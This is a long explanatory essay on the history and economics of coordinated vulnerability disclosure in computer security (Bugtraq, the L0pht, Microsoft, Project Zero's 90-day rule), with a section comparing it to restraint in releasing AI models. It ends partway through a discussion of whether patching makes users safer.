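# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for restraint in releasing AI models

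## What is coordinated disclosure, and which part of AI is being compared with it?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or coordinated disclosure, is a computer security practice in which someone who finds a security flaw in software tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to repair it, and then publishes the details. Researchers once fought over whether to publish such flaws immediately, and most came to accept this compromise. The practice interests people who work on AI because developers now build models that can give many users dangerous abilities, and there are few settled rules about when to hold such a model back. Security researchers are scattered, competitive and often suspicious of authority, yet most of them temporarily withhold information that would help attackers.

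### The terms, and one flaw in the Mac

On 28 November 2017 Lemi Orhan Ergin, a Turkish software developer, asked Apple on Twitter whether it knew about a security flaw in High Sierra, the newest version of its Mac operating system. Anyone could log in by typing "root" as the user name, leaving the password blank and clicking the login button several times. Root is the account with power over nearly everything on the machine. Krebs on Security (2017) printed the tweet, and Pullen (2017), in *Major Apple Vulnerability Lets Anyone Log Into Macs*, confirmed the same day that the method worked.

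A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines it a little more widely, as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. In the macOS High Sierra flaw, the unwritten policy was that a login needs a password. Apple traced the failure to a logic error in the code that checks credentials, according to TechTarget's *Serious macOS flaw in High Sierra allows attackers to log in* (2017).

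An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability. Ergin's was short enough to fit in a tweet, so he could hardly describe the problem without showing people how to attack. Vulnerability reports usually give attackers less help. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, says attackers would need to do substantial further work to turn one of its typical reports into a real attack.

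Apple was the vendor, the term for whoever makes or maintains the affected software, including unpaid volunteers on open-source projects. On 29 November it released a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability. Until then the vulnerability was a zero-day, meaning that no fix existed. Mac owners could still protect themselves by setting a password for the root account, and many presumably did so only because they had read about the tweet.

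An embargo is the period in which the people who know the details keep them private. It is unclear whether Apple had one. Ergin wrote afterwards that colleagues at his company had reported the problem to Apple on 23 November, and that users had discussed it on Apple's developer forum as early as 13 November. WIRED asked Apple to confirm that it had received the report but had no answer by publication. If Ergin's account is right, Apple had five days' notice of a problem that was already partly public.

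### What a finder can do

The finder is the person, team or AI system that discovers a vulnerability. A finder can say nothing, tell everyone, or tell the vendor first.

There can be respectable reasons for not disclosing a vulnerability. CERT/CC's guide lists some ordinary ones: the finder is busy, the code belongs to someone else, or the product has reached the end of its life. Other people keep quiet because they intend to use the vulnerability or sell it. In either case users stay exposed, because someone else could find the same vulnerability, which security researchers call rediscovery.

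Full disclosure means publishing all the details to everyone at once, with or without warning the vendor. It alerts users and puts public pressure on the vendor, but it also gives attackers the information they need. In an unusually large recent case, a pseudonymous researcher known as bikini began posting exploits on 27 June 2026 for zero-days in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the VLC media player. Within days the collection held more than 30. Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, interviewed bikini, who had warned none of the maintainers. Bikini said the purpose was educational, because newcomers learn more from an exploit that works today than from a write-up of one that works only on outdated software. A security analyst quoted by Poireault said that by early July attackers were using the most severe of the vulnerabilities,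 which was in a library that programs use to make encrypted connections.

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately, which gives the vendor time to fix it before the details are published. CERT/CC uses the term for this whole process and sets its own deadlines within it. This broad sense is now the common one, though older texts say "responsible disclosure". Project Zero's explanation of its own rules reserves the term for an older arrangement in which the vendor alone chose the publication date.

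### One report over 90 days

Suppose a researcher at Project Zero finds a vulnerability in another company's video player. On day 0 the researcher sends a detailed technical description and the deadline to the vendor's official address for security reports. Project Zero keeps the entry in its own tracker closed to outsiders. In a trial that began in 2025, the team also announces within a week that it has reported a vulnerability to that vendor and when the deadline falls, without describing the vulnerability.

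The vendor should then acknowledge the report, but the arrangement often fails at this step. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers who maintain software in PHP, a language behind many websites, that if they stay silent, well-meaning reporters get frustrated and eventually publish on their own. Acknowledging a report does not mean accepting that it is right. The maintainers still have to find out whether they are looking at a serious vulnerability, a duplicate, a harmless error or a mistake by the reporter.

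If the report is valid, the vendor prioritizes it, finds the cause, and writes and tests a patch. Project Zero's researchers often suggest the patch themselves, and they have several times found that a vendor's first attempt was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. The process is harder when other companies have built the faulty code into their own products, because they need the fix too. According to CERT/CC's guide, a leak becomes more likely with every party that joins an embargo and every week it lasts.

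If a vendor never answers, an independent finder can turn to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and sets dates. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC, tries to reach the vendor and typically plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to alert the companies that build on the product, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes anyway. A finder who gave up on a vendor and went to CERT/CC on day 30 could therefore expect publication around day 75. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also suggests using a coordinator as a go-between to conceal the finder's name from vendors with a record of retaliating or threatening lawsuits.

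Project Zero opens its tracker entry to the public on day 90, whether or not a patch exists. Until recently, it waited another 30 days if the vendor had fixed the problem in time, so that users could install the update. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November 2026 that the team had dropped this extra period and would shorten the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Deadlines seldom expire before a vulnerability is fixed. By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch. The finder usually receives credit when a vulnerability is published. CERT/CC promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to name the reporter unless the reporter objects, and to post the vendor's account when the vendor disagrees.

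The 90-day period is a convention. CERT/CC's standard period is 45 days, and the security company VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Project Zero allows seven days when attackers are already using a vulnerability, but it extended the period to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of vulnerabilities in the design of most modern processors. Finders disagree far more about the length of the period than about whether to give vendors notice and set a limit.

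### Why it counts as a norm

Coordinated disclosure is a norm, meaning a rule that members of a group mostly follow, expect one another to follow, and criticise one another for breaking. Those expectations distinguish a norm from a habit, and it lacks the courts and penalties that back a law. The pressure to warn the vendor first comes mostly from other people in the field, though the law plays a small part. Statutes against computer intrusion can apply to some security research, and a contract may bind a finder who accepts a vendor's money. Even CERT/CC, which has as much standing as almost anyone in the field, writes that its guide is not a standard and that it claims no authority to decide how things ought to be done.

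Ergin felt that pressure within hours. Critics on Twitter called his message "completely irresponsible", and Tim Erlin of the security company Tripwire told TechTarget that such publicity spreads the information as widely as possible among attackers and gives them a reason to hurry. Ergin replied that his colleagues had told Apple, that the matter was already on a public forum, and that he meant only to warn people. He argued that he had kept to the spirit of the rule and did not dispute the rule itself.

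The same pattern appeared in October 2026 around a set of severe PHP vulnerabilities nicknamed PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation had arranged for everyone to release fixes together. In *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, Gooding (2026) reported the foundation's complaint that Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages, had released fixes early. Attackers can compare a fixed program with the old one to work out what changed, so an early fix for some users can put the rest at risk. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks had justified the decision. His defence also appealed to the norm, which recognises active attacks as a reason to release fixes sooner.

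It is unclear whether the facts supported him. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that the reports did not hold up. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, wrote on the same day that the first exploitation attempts dated from 17 October, four days before the patches.

Space Rogue, a veteran of the hacker group L0pht, has supported full disclosure for decades and still thinks publishing a zero-day is sometimes the right response to a vendor who refuses to act. But he objected angrily when another security company published details of a vulnerability in November 2026, about six hours before an embargo ended, while his own employer was waiting. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) told companies that dislike an embargo to refuse it or negotiate another date, and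 warned that researchers will stop inviting those who accept one and then break it. Exclusion would hurt a security company because advance notice lets it protect its customers on the first day.

Not everyone follows coordinated disclosure. Bikini had followed it before but chose not to this time. In May 2026 Microsoft publicly urged researchers to return to the practice after someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse published several Windows zero-days. Vendors have obligations under the norm too, and that researcher blamed a breakdown in Microsoft's handling of the process (The Hacker News, 2026). In *Coordinated disclosure is dead. Is it?*, a talk to open-source developers, Segitz (2026) describes coordinated disclosure as the default but still thinks it is worth asking whether the practice is dead.

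### Three comparisons with AI

An AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training that a computer combines with a user's input to calculate the output. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor and refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. It cannot take back output a user already has, such as an exploit, but it can stop the model from producing more.

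When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, and the developer loses control of it. People copy it to private machines and other websites, and they can train it further, including in ways that make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can delete the original link or publish a safer version, and well-meaning users may switch to it, but someone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old copy. A software patch works because the people at risk want to install it, whereas the person who holds a hazardous model is often not the one at risk.

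People compare coordinated disclosure with at least three different things in AI, which are easy to confuse. The main comparison is with restraint in releasing a model. If a developer has built a model that would materially help its users cause serious harm, should it wait, limit access or warn others first, and could a norm among developers bring that about with little help from the law? Two other comparisons address different questions but provide evidence on this one.

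One practice compared with coordinated disclosure is the reporting of flaws in AI models themselves. For example, someone finds a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards and tells the developer. This is close to ordinary disclosure as long as there is somebody to tell, but CERT/CC encountered a case where there was not. It had published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors), including those that sort images, will mislabel inputs that an attacker has subtly altered. The inventors of the method had not put it into any product, and CERT/CC had no practical way to identify everyone who had. Model release may present a similar problem, because it may be unclear who could remove the danger if notified.

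Reporting ordinary software vulnerabilities that AI models find, or help people find, is a separate matter. The existing disclosure norm still applies, but to many more vulnerabilities. Bikini credited OpenAI's models and tools with automating the search. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers can work from a patch to an exploit in almost no time. If secrecy delays attackers less than it used to, the case for withholding models would weaken along with the case for withholding vulnerabilities.

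The most direct attempt to borrow from coordinated disclosure for model release is Responsible Advanced Access, a proposal by Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the American cable company Comcast, published by Aspen Digital. Developers currently decide alone who may use a model with strong hacking abilities before the public can. Garg and colleagues want public rules instead, which would settle who is eligible, what participants owe in return, in what order access widens, who convenes the parties and who sets the terms. Their best argument is that no single developer knows all the equipment that power grids, banks and telephone networks run on, so private choices will leave some of it undefended. A company like Comcast would be a natural candidate for early access, which gives Garg and colleagues a stake in what the rules say. The scheme also depends on the developer being able to widen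 access one group at a time, which for an open-weight model is possible only until the first public download.

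## How did researchers move from publishing everything to warning vendors first?

In the early 1990s, software vendors had much the same freedom over vulnerabilities that AI developers now have over models. A vendor who learned of a vulnerability chose when to fix it and, in practice, often whether the public heard about it. Some hackers ended this by publishing what they found. Vendors and hackers argued for about twenty years, often bad-temperedly, before settling on private notice with a deadline, and vendors changed their position at least as much as hackers did.

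### CERT/CC and Bugtraq

In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, spread through the early internet, and an informal network of users had to respond. The next month the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (1988), announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which became CERT/CC, to serve researchers who used the network. According to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*, it was one of several round-the-clock teams that organisations set up after the worm.

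CERT/CC published vague advisories about vulnerabilities. Its staff processed each report first and sometimes removed information. They also did not publicize vulnerabilities that had no fix, as Luening (2000) reported for CNET, so a vendor could prevent an advisory by never writing a patch.

On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post details of security flaws. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of hackers who became security professionals, describes the list's first exchange. A hacker named Peter Shipley posted a message under the title of a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked him for supplying exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". People wrote to the list from NASA addresses as well as from hackers' own domains.

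Bugtraq never published quite everything. Chasin wrote in his welcome message that the list's purpose was to prevent the use of vulnerabilities, not to break into systems. In June 1995 he began screening messages, at first to reduce chatter. Screening later helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and exploits with malicious programs hidden in them.

Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers already knew a good deal. If attack methods were already circulating underground, a vague advisory mainly withheld information from system administrators. With the details, administrators could check their own organisation's machines and perhaps protect them before a patch existed. Opponents replied that publication gave some attackers methods they had not known, and that using publication to press vendors for a fix was close to extortion.

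The argument about pressure came from experience. *Hacking Security*, a second article by Goerzen and Coleman, reports that hackers in the mid-1990s did notify vendors when they found vulnerabilities. The vendors frequently dismissed the reports as "theoretical" and told their users that the only danger came from hackers. The L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, responded with the slogan "make the theoretical practical". A vendor could argue for months about whether a written description was a real threat, but it was much harder to dispute a program that customers could run themselves. Warning the vendor first was therefore already familiar in the 1990s, and some hackers had stopped relying on it because it had not worked.

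### The campaign against Microsoft

Microsoft faced more of this than any other company. By 1997 Windows NT, its main operating system for businesses, took up so much of Bugtraq that a consultant named Russ Cooper started a separate mailing list for it. In March of that year Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the system's list of scrambled passwords. Microsoft was marketing Windows NT as a safer alternative to Unix, an older family of operating systems. The company denied that pwdump revealed a vulnerability and said the tool only showed why customers should protect their administrator accounts. Most security specialists disagreed.

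That summer a hacker called Hobbit listed problems in Microsoft's products at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Paul Leach, Microsoft's director of NT architecture, twice interrupted from the audience to dispute his claims about encryption. Before DEF CON, the hacker convention that followed, Microsoft employees quietly took Hobbit and two other critics, Yobie Benjamin and Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the L0pht, to dinner. Benjamin called it a good first effort. Zatko said he had been ready to walk out after about seven minutes because the Microsoft people were "so not getting it". Microsoft's marketing director for Windows NT told a trade newspaper that hackers did a service and that the company was listening.

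The hostility continued after the dinner. A couple of weeks later, the L0pht posted a long, insulting message about Windows NT to Bugtraq and other lists, along with technical details of a new version of L0phtCrack, its program for recovering Windows passwords. The group said the program would help administrators whose users had forgotten their passwords. In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, promoted Back Orifice, which let a person control someone else's Windows machine remotely, with or without the owner's consent. Back Orifice is harder to defend as a warning to administrators, because people with little skill could use it to attack. When Microsoft protested, the group issued a "morality alert" arguing that the company was trying to escape responsibility for selling a "digital sieve".

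Researchers and vendors then began working together. A member of the L0pht described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". In 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security company that advertised the hackers it employed. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority under the name "trustworthy computing". Microsoft hired Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake, and she started a conference at which hackers presented their work to the company.

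It is difficult to say how much of this the hackers caused. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's report and the source of the first article, gives them much of the credit and draws on dozens of interviews as well as archives. But the charge that Microsoft stonewalled its critics comes from the people they interviewed. The dotcom boom, government fears of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and a run of destructive worms in 2001 also pushed in the same direction. At the least, the campaign had made vendors take the threat of publication seriously, and the rules that people now began to write all depended on that threat.

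### Five days, then 45

In June 2000 a hacker known as rain forest puppy posted a set of guidelines called RFPolicy to Bugtraq. Vendors had been complaining that nobody gave them a chance, or that people who found vulnerabilities had ignored some unwritten standard of notice. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) set out a written one. The announcement said that rain forest puppy would follow the policy from then on. Nobody else had to, but others were welcome to copy or change it.

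More than 400 suggestions came in, and in October rain forest puppy published a revised version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*. It gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. If no answer came, the finder should publish. If the vendor did answer, it had to send updates at least every five working days, and in return the finder should help reproduce the problem and wait for as long as the vendor had good reasons for delay. The five days were a deadline for the vendor's first reply, although people sometimes took them for a deadline to produce a patch. The policy set no fixed limit on how long the repair could take.

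The vendor was also expected to credit the finder, who might otherwise refuse to cooperate the next time. Rain forest puppy discouraged payment because it could look like extortion, a view that bug bounties later overturned. RFPolicy's response to vendors who wanted more than five days was that vendors were generally not entitled to any. The finder still controlled publication under RFPolicy but agreed to use that control predictably.

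CERT/CC moved towards the same position from the other direction. On 3 October 2000 it announced on Bugtraq that it would now publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC (2000) allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using the vulnerability. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, and quoted Shawn Hernan, the head of its vulnerability team, as saying that the industry was "moving away from polar extremes".

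Elias Levy, who then ran Bugtraq, told Government Technology that the change came about because CERT/CC was hiring young programmers who had grown up with full disclosure. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that 45 days of silence would help attackers, who did not need that long. Even so, CERT/CC had given up its practice of staying silent until a fix appeared. Vendors who had relied on that silence lost more from this change than from RFPolicy, because newspapers and governments listened to CERT/CC.

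### "Information anarchy"

Microsoft's most forceful reply came a year later. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), by the head of its Security Response Center, blamed the security community for helping the people who wrote five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda. All five used vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, a practice Culp called "information anarchy". Some of the worm writers had copied the published exploit down to the file names.

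He then disputed the reasons people gave for it. He wrote that administrators did not need to know how an exploit worked to install a patch, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. The instructions did not frighten users into protecting themselves either, since some patches had been available for as much as a year when the worms struck. As for pressure on vendors, Culp warned that if openness kept leading to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect their customers. He did not say what those were, but the warning can easily be read as a threat to say less about vulnerabilities.

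The copied file names are good evidence that published exploits helped the worms' authors, but they do little to support warning vendors first, because the vendors had fixed the vulnerabilities before the worms appeared. Culp believed that most of the community already told the vendor and waited for a patch. He wanted people to stop publishing working instructions even after the patch was out. This was a separate and larger request, and coordinated disclosure has never fully settled it.

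Culp suggested that companies ask security consultants for their policy on "information anarchy" before hiring them. Consultants who published exploits could then lose work, even though no law forbade publishing them. Culp also promised that Microsoft would build a consensus across the industry, and several of the people who tried to put that consensus in writing met at a Microsoft conference that November.

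### Two attempts at a common rulebook

One result was a draft standard that Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted in February 2002 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* traces the draft to discussions at the conference. Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Wysopal, of @stake, had been a member of the L0pht under the name Weld Pond, and rain forest puppy had thanked him for help with the first RFPolicy.

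*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) required vendors to accept reports from non-customers, acknowledge them within seven days, and credit any finder who had followed the process. It recommended that vendors send updates every seven days and try to fix the vulnerability within 30 days, and required them to give specific reasons if they could not fix it in that time.

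The finder's main duty was to be patient. Finders should give more time to a vendor acting in good faith, and if they met with silence or a refusal, they should bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC before going public. Once a fix was out, the vendor could ask everyone to hold back the technical details for up to 30 more days so that customers could install it. Christey and Wysopal admitted that this grace period had drawbacks, because some customers wanted the details to judge the fix, and makers of scanners and intrusion detectors needed them to build their products. This answers part of Culp's aspirin argument, since defenders sometimes need to know how a vulnerability works.

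Much of the criticism was about who got to define "responsible". Others objected to the delays, and Christey (2002) defended the 30 days in an August 2002 post on Bugtraq. He conceded that nobody had good statistics on how long vendors needed, so the number was largely a guess. His example was a recent vulnerability in zlib, compression software, where he thought it reasonable to assume that coordination had taken more than a day.

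The two men withdrew the draft because many members of the IETF's security group doubted that a body for technical protocols should set rules for "human practices". Christey said in December that they had looked for another organisation to take it on, but that few had the IETF's international reach.

Vendors and security companies then tried to write disclosure guidelines themselves. The Organization for Internet Safety, whose members included Microsoft and Oracle, began in September 2002, according to IT World Canada's *Group issues framework for vulnerability reports*. The group published a draft in June 2003 and the first full version that summer. OODA Loop summarised the terms as typically 30 days for the vendor to fix a vulnerability, followed by 30 days in which nobody released details that would help attackers. Christey and Wysopal had chosen the same periods. The draft also recommended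 binding arbitration when a vendor and a finder could not agree. Datamation's *Draft Vuln Warning Guidelines Released* connected this recommendation with two recent public disputes of that kind.

Many people welcomed the guidelines, but Fisher (2003) reported in *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process* that they were also "drawing fire" from researchers. On Bugtraq, Coombs (2003) objected that some security companies and researchers earned money from this sort of process. He thought that "the economic interests of the few" should not outweigh everyone else's, and he gave Microsoft as an example of what happens when they do. The waiting periods were not new, so who wrote the guidelines seems to have mattered a good deal to him. The guidelines were voluntary, and critics like Coombs had no reason to follow them.

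### The hackers who rejected all publication

Some underground hackers disliked both camps. In the early 2000s they gathered under the name "anti-security", and many of them believed only underground hackers should know about exploits. Goerzen and Coleman call this outlook technocratic and even aristocratic, though they also describe the movement as full of contradictions. Like Culp, these hackers opposed publishing exploits. But they did not want to tell vendors either, so a vulnerability would stay open for as long as the people who knew of it could keep it secret.

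Hackers who opposed publishing vulnerabilities were especially hostile to hackers who had gone into business. As the security industry kept growing, some opponents of publication urged their peers to break into security professionals' systems, in a campaign named after Project Mayhem in the film *Fight Club*. The break-ins succeeded often enough that security professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage. Around 2010, an offshoot of the activist group Anonymous took the name AntiSec and targeted governments and companies over surveillance. By then the attempt to stop publication had clearly failed, and the argument was about how long the finder of a vulnerability should wait before publishing it.

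### Five days in June 2010

On Saturday 5 June 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google's office in Switzerland, told Microsoft about a vulnerability in the Windows XP help system that could let a malicious web page run commands on a visitor's computer. Microsoft confirmed receipt the same day. In the early hours of 10 June, Swiss time, Ormandy published the vulnerability with a working exploit on the Full Disclosure mailing list. *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly* (Ormandy, 2010) also included instructions for switching off the affected feature and an unofficial fix for people who needed the feature.

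He gave two reasons. The help system had been a target several times before, so he thought there was a significant chance that attackers had already studied it. He also said Microsoft would have ignored him if he had reported the underlying error without an exploit. He said he spoke only for himself, but much of the press coverage mentioned his employer. In a statement carried by Help Net Security's *0-day Windows flaw published by Google researcher* (2010), Microsoft complained that he had waited less than four days.

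Ormandy and Microsoft never agreed on what had happened in between. Ormandy wrote on Twitter, as quoted by iTnews, that he had spent five days "trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days". Microsoft told Computerworld that it had only asked for the rest of the week to decide (*Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*). Both accounts may be accurate, since Ormandy wanted a commitment and Microsoft was not ready to give one, but that does not explain why he could not wait until Friday. Bradley (2010), a Bugtraq subscriber, asked him roughly that. She pointed out that Microsoft had just released an unusually large set of patches and said she would have sent a lot more emails before publishing. He replied that he had no time to hold her hand through the disclosure debate and referred her to some essays.

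On 20 July 2010, Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* accused vendors of using responsible disclosure to delay repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same vulnerabilities. It proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical vulnerability in widely used software. If a vendor missed the deadline, the finder could publish an analysis along with any steps users could take to protect themselves. In September, Google added that the limit was not a punishment. It accepted that some repairs would take longer, but said that after 60 days users were usually better off knowing enough to protect themselves.

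The post also criticized the word "responsible" for implying that anyone who published early was behaving badly. Microsoft dropped the word that same week. In *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, a security strategist at Microsoft, asked people to use the new name. She credited it to a conversation with Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation. She also quoted a recent message from Wysopal, who had put "responsible" in the title of his own draft eight years earlier but now thought the word was too loaded and preferred "coordinated".

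Microsoft denied that Ormandy had forced the change, and the dates support the denial. Microsoft's *Listening on all ports* (2010) pointed out that the committee drafting an international standard on the subject had already removed "responsible" from the standard's title in April.

Microsoft, which had published Culp's essay, made real concessions in its new policy. It now said explicitly that details could come out before a patch if attacks had begun. It also offered to work with finders who still believed in full disclosure, and promised to follow the same process when its own staff found vulnerabilities in other companies' products. Mike Reavey, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, slightly understated these changes when he told Computerworld that the new policy was the old one, "just renamed".

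Microsoft would not accept a fixed deadline. Moussouris wrote that a patch which failed in even 1% of tests could affect millions of customers, and Reavey said that no single period would suit every case. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, agreed, noting that most of Google's software ran on its own servers and that the main exception, the Chrome browser, was simpler to repair than an operating system. Dan Kaminsky, who had coordinated a huge repair of the internet's address system two years earlier, thought Microsoft had left out the fundamental question of how long a finder should wait. Dino Dai Zovi, another well-known researcher, was pleased that the word "responsible" had been dropped. He was also impressed that the 60-day proposal came from a vendor, since Google would have to meet the same deadline when somebody found a vulnerability in its own products.

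### Project Zero and the 90-day rule

Four years later Google founded Project Zero, a team that would look for vulnerabilities full time. Evans (2014) promised in *Announcing Project Zero* that the team would report each vulnerability only to the vendor and log it in a database that would later be open to the public and show how long the fix had taken. He mentioned fixes in "a reasonable time" but gave no number. The team's deadline was 90 days, longer than the 60 that Google had proposed for critical vulnerabilities in 2010.

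The rule soon caused a dispute. In January 2015 Google published a vulnerability in a Microsoft product two days before the company's regular monthly patches, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft (2015) conceded that Google had kept to its announced timetable but said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) argued that ten years earlier Microsoft had imposed a self-serving disclosure policy on an industry full of consultants who depended on its business, and was now complaining because Google had done the same.

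Both complaints have some merit. A deadline is of little use if it is extended whenever a large vendor asks, and Google had applied this one as announced. But it is hard to see what Windows users gained from learning about the vulnerability on a Sunday when the patch was due on Tuesday.

The following month Google changed the rule to give vendors extra time if they committed to releasing a patch on a specific day within two weeks after the deadline. Microsoft would have had its two extra days under these terms. Deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or American public holidays. Google (2015) also applied the 90-day deadline to researchers elsewhere in the company and said that Chrome and Android would get no special treatment. It described 90 days as a middle course between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from finders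 and reports them to vendors.

Google, Ormandy's employer, now waited 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, compared with the five days he had waited. A vendor could extend this to 104 days by naming a date for its patch. In exchange, vendors could no longer get an open-ended delay by asking, except in extreme circumstances.

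## Does warning the vendor first, with a deadline, make users safer?

Google chose its 90-day deadline as a compromise between existing ones, not by calculation. By then economists and security researchers had spent a decade studying whether such deadlines helped users, and on balance their evidence suggests they did. Vendors patch faster under pressure, and attackers seemed fairly unlikely to find the same vulnerability during an embargo of a few months. AI models have since made it much more likely that someone else will find the same vulnerability, which led two prominent vulnerability finders to announce shorter deadlines in November 2026.

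### The costs on each side of a deadline

Suppose a finder reports a vulnerability on day 0 and plans to publish it on day *T*. The vendor releases a patch on day *P*. Until the finder publishes, an attacker may discover the vulnerability independently and use it quietly. If the patch is late, there are also *P* − *T* days on which any attacker can read about a vulnerability that has no fix. The expected harm before the patch is roughly:

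*a* × (expected days on which an attacker secretly has the vulnerability) + *b* × (days on which it is public and unpatched)

*a* and *b* are the damage done per day in each situation. *b* is usually larger, because publication informs every attacker at once. It also informs users, some of whom can protect themselves, as Mac owners did in 2017 by setting a root password.

A vendor that expects the finder to publish on day 90 will probably put more people on the repair than one that expects no deadline. If the finder could not affect when the patch arrived, publishing before the patch would rarely make sense. A long embargo makes the patch more likely to be ready by the deadline, but it also gives attackers more time to find the vulnerability themselves.

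*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem with two players. A social planner, representing a public-interest body such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. Faster work costs the vendor more, while much of the damage from attacks falls on its customers, so the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society as a whole. The planner cannot order a patch or impose a fine. Its best policy is to shorten the protected period, which makes delay more expensive for the vendor. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on exactly the day the period ends.

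Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose how good the patch is, since users are less willing to install a bad one. In the model, a longer period does not always produce a better patch. In another version, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature. Early publication then does less damage, which gives the planner more leverage and shortens the period further. Total harm can still rise, because users without a workaround are exposed sooner.

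The planner in this model weighs everyone's losses. In practice the finder usually picks the deadline, and finders also care about their reputation and their customers, and sometimes about embarrassing a rival. So the model supports having a deadline, but it doesn't show whether a particular finder has picked a good one.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game in which a vendor discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update, users decide whether to install it, and a hacker chooses how to attack. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could search for zero-days with little effort anyway. If searching takes a lot of effort, the hacker can instead use what the update reveals to attack everyone who has not installed it. AI that made searching easier would therefore remove one reason for not disclosing vulnerabilities.

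### Do vendors patch faster under pressure?

Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang tested the claim about pressure in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that publishing an unpatched vulnerability multiplied the chance that a patch would appear at any given moment by nearly two and a half. Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source vendors.

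For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing its patch on any given day, half of such patches would arrive within 69 days. If the daily chance were 2.5%, half would arrive within 28 days.

The study was observational, so the vulnerabilities that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways the records did not capture. The extra speed also came after publication, when users were already exposed. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to get the same effort from a vendor through the threat of publication alone.

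Project Zero's record is better evidence about the threat of publication. About 95.5% of the vulnerabilities it had reported up to July 2025 were patched before it published the details, which is high compared with the 1990s. But Project Zero has no comparable group of vulnerabilities that it reported without a deadline, so it is unclear how many would have been patched on time anyway. Vendors may also have prioritized Google's reports over more serious ones from people with less influence.

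### Rescorla's doubt

Faster patches make users safer only if finding and patching vulnerabilities does some good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it did. He found no good evidence that a program runs short of vulnerabilities as people keep searching it. His data were consistent with people finding them at the same rate for years. The usual argument for patching, that every vulnerability removed leaves one fewer for attackers, implies that the rate should fall.

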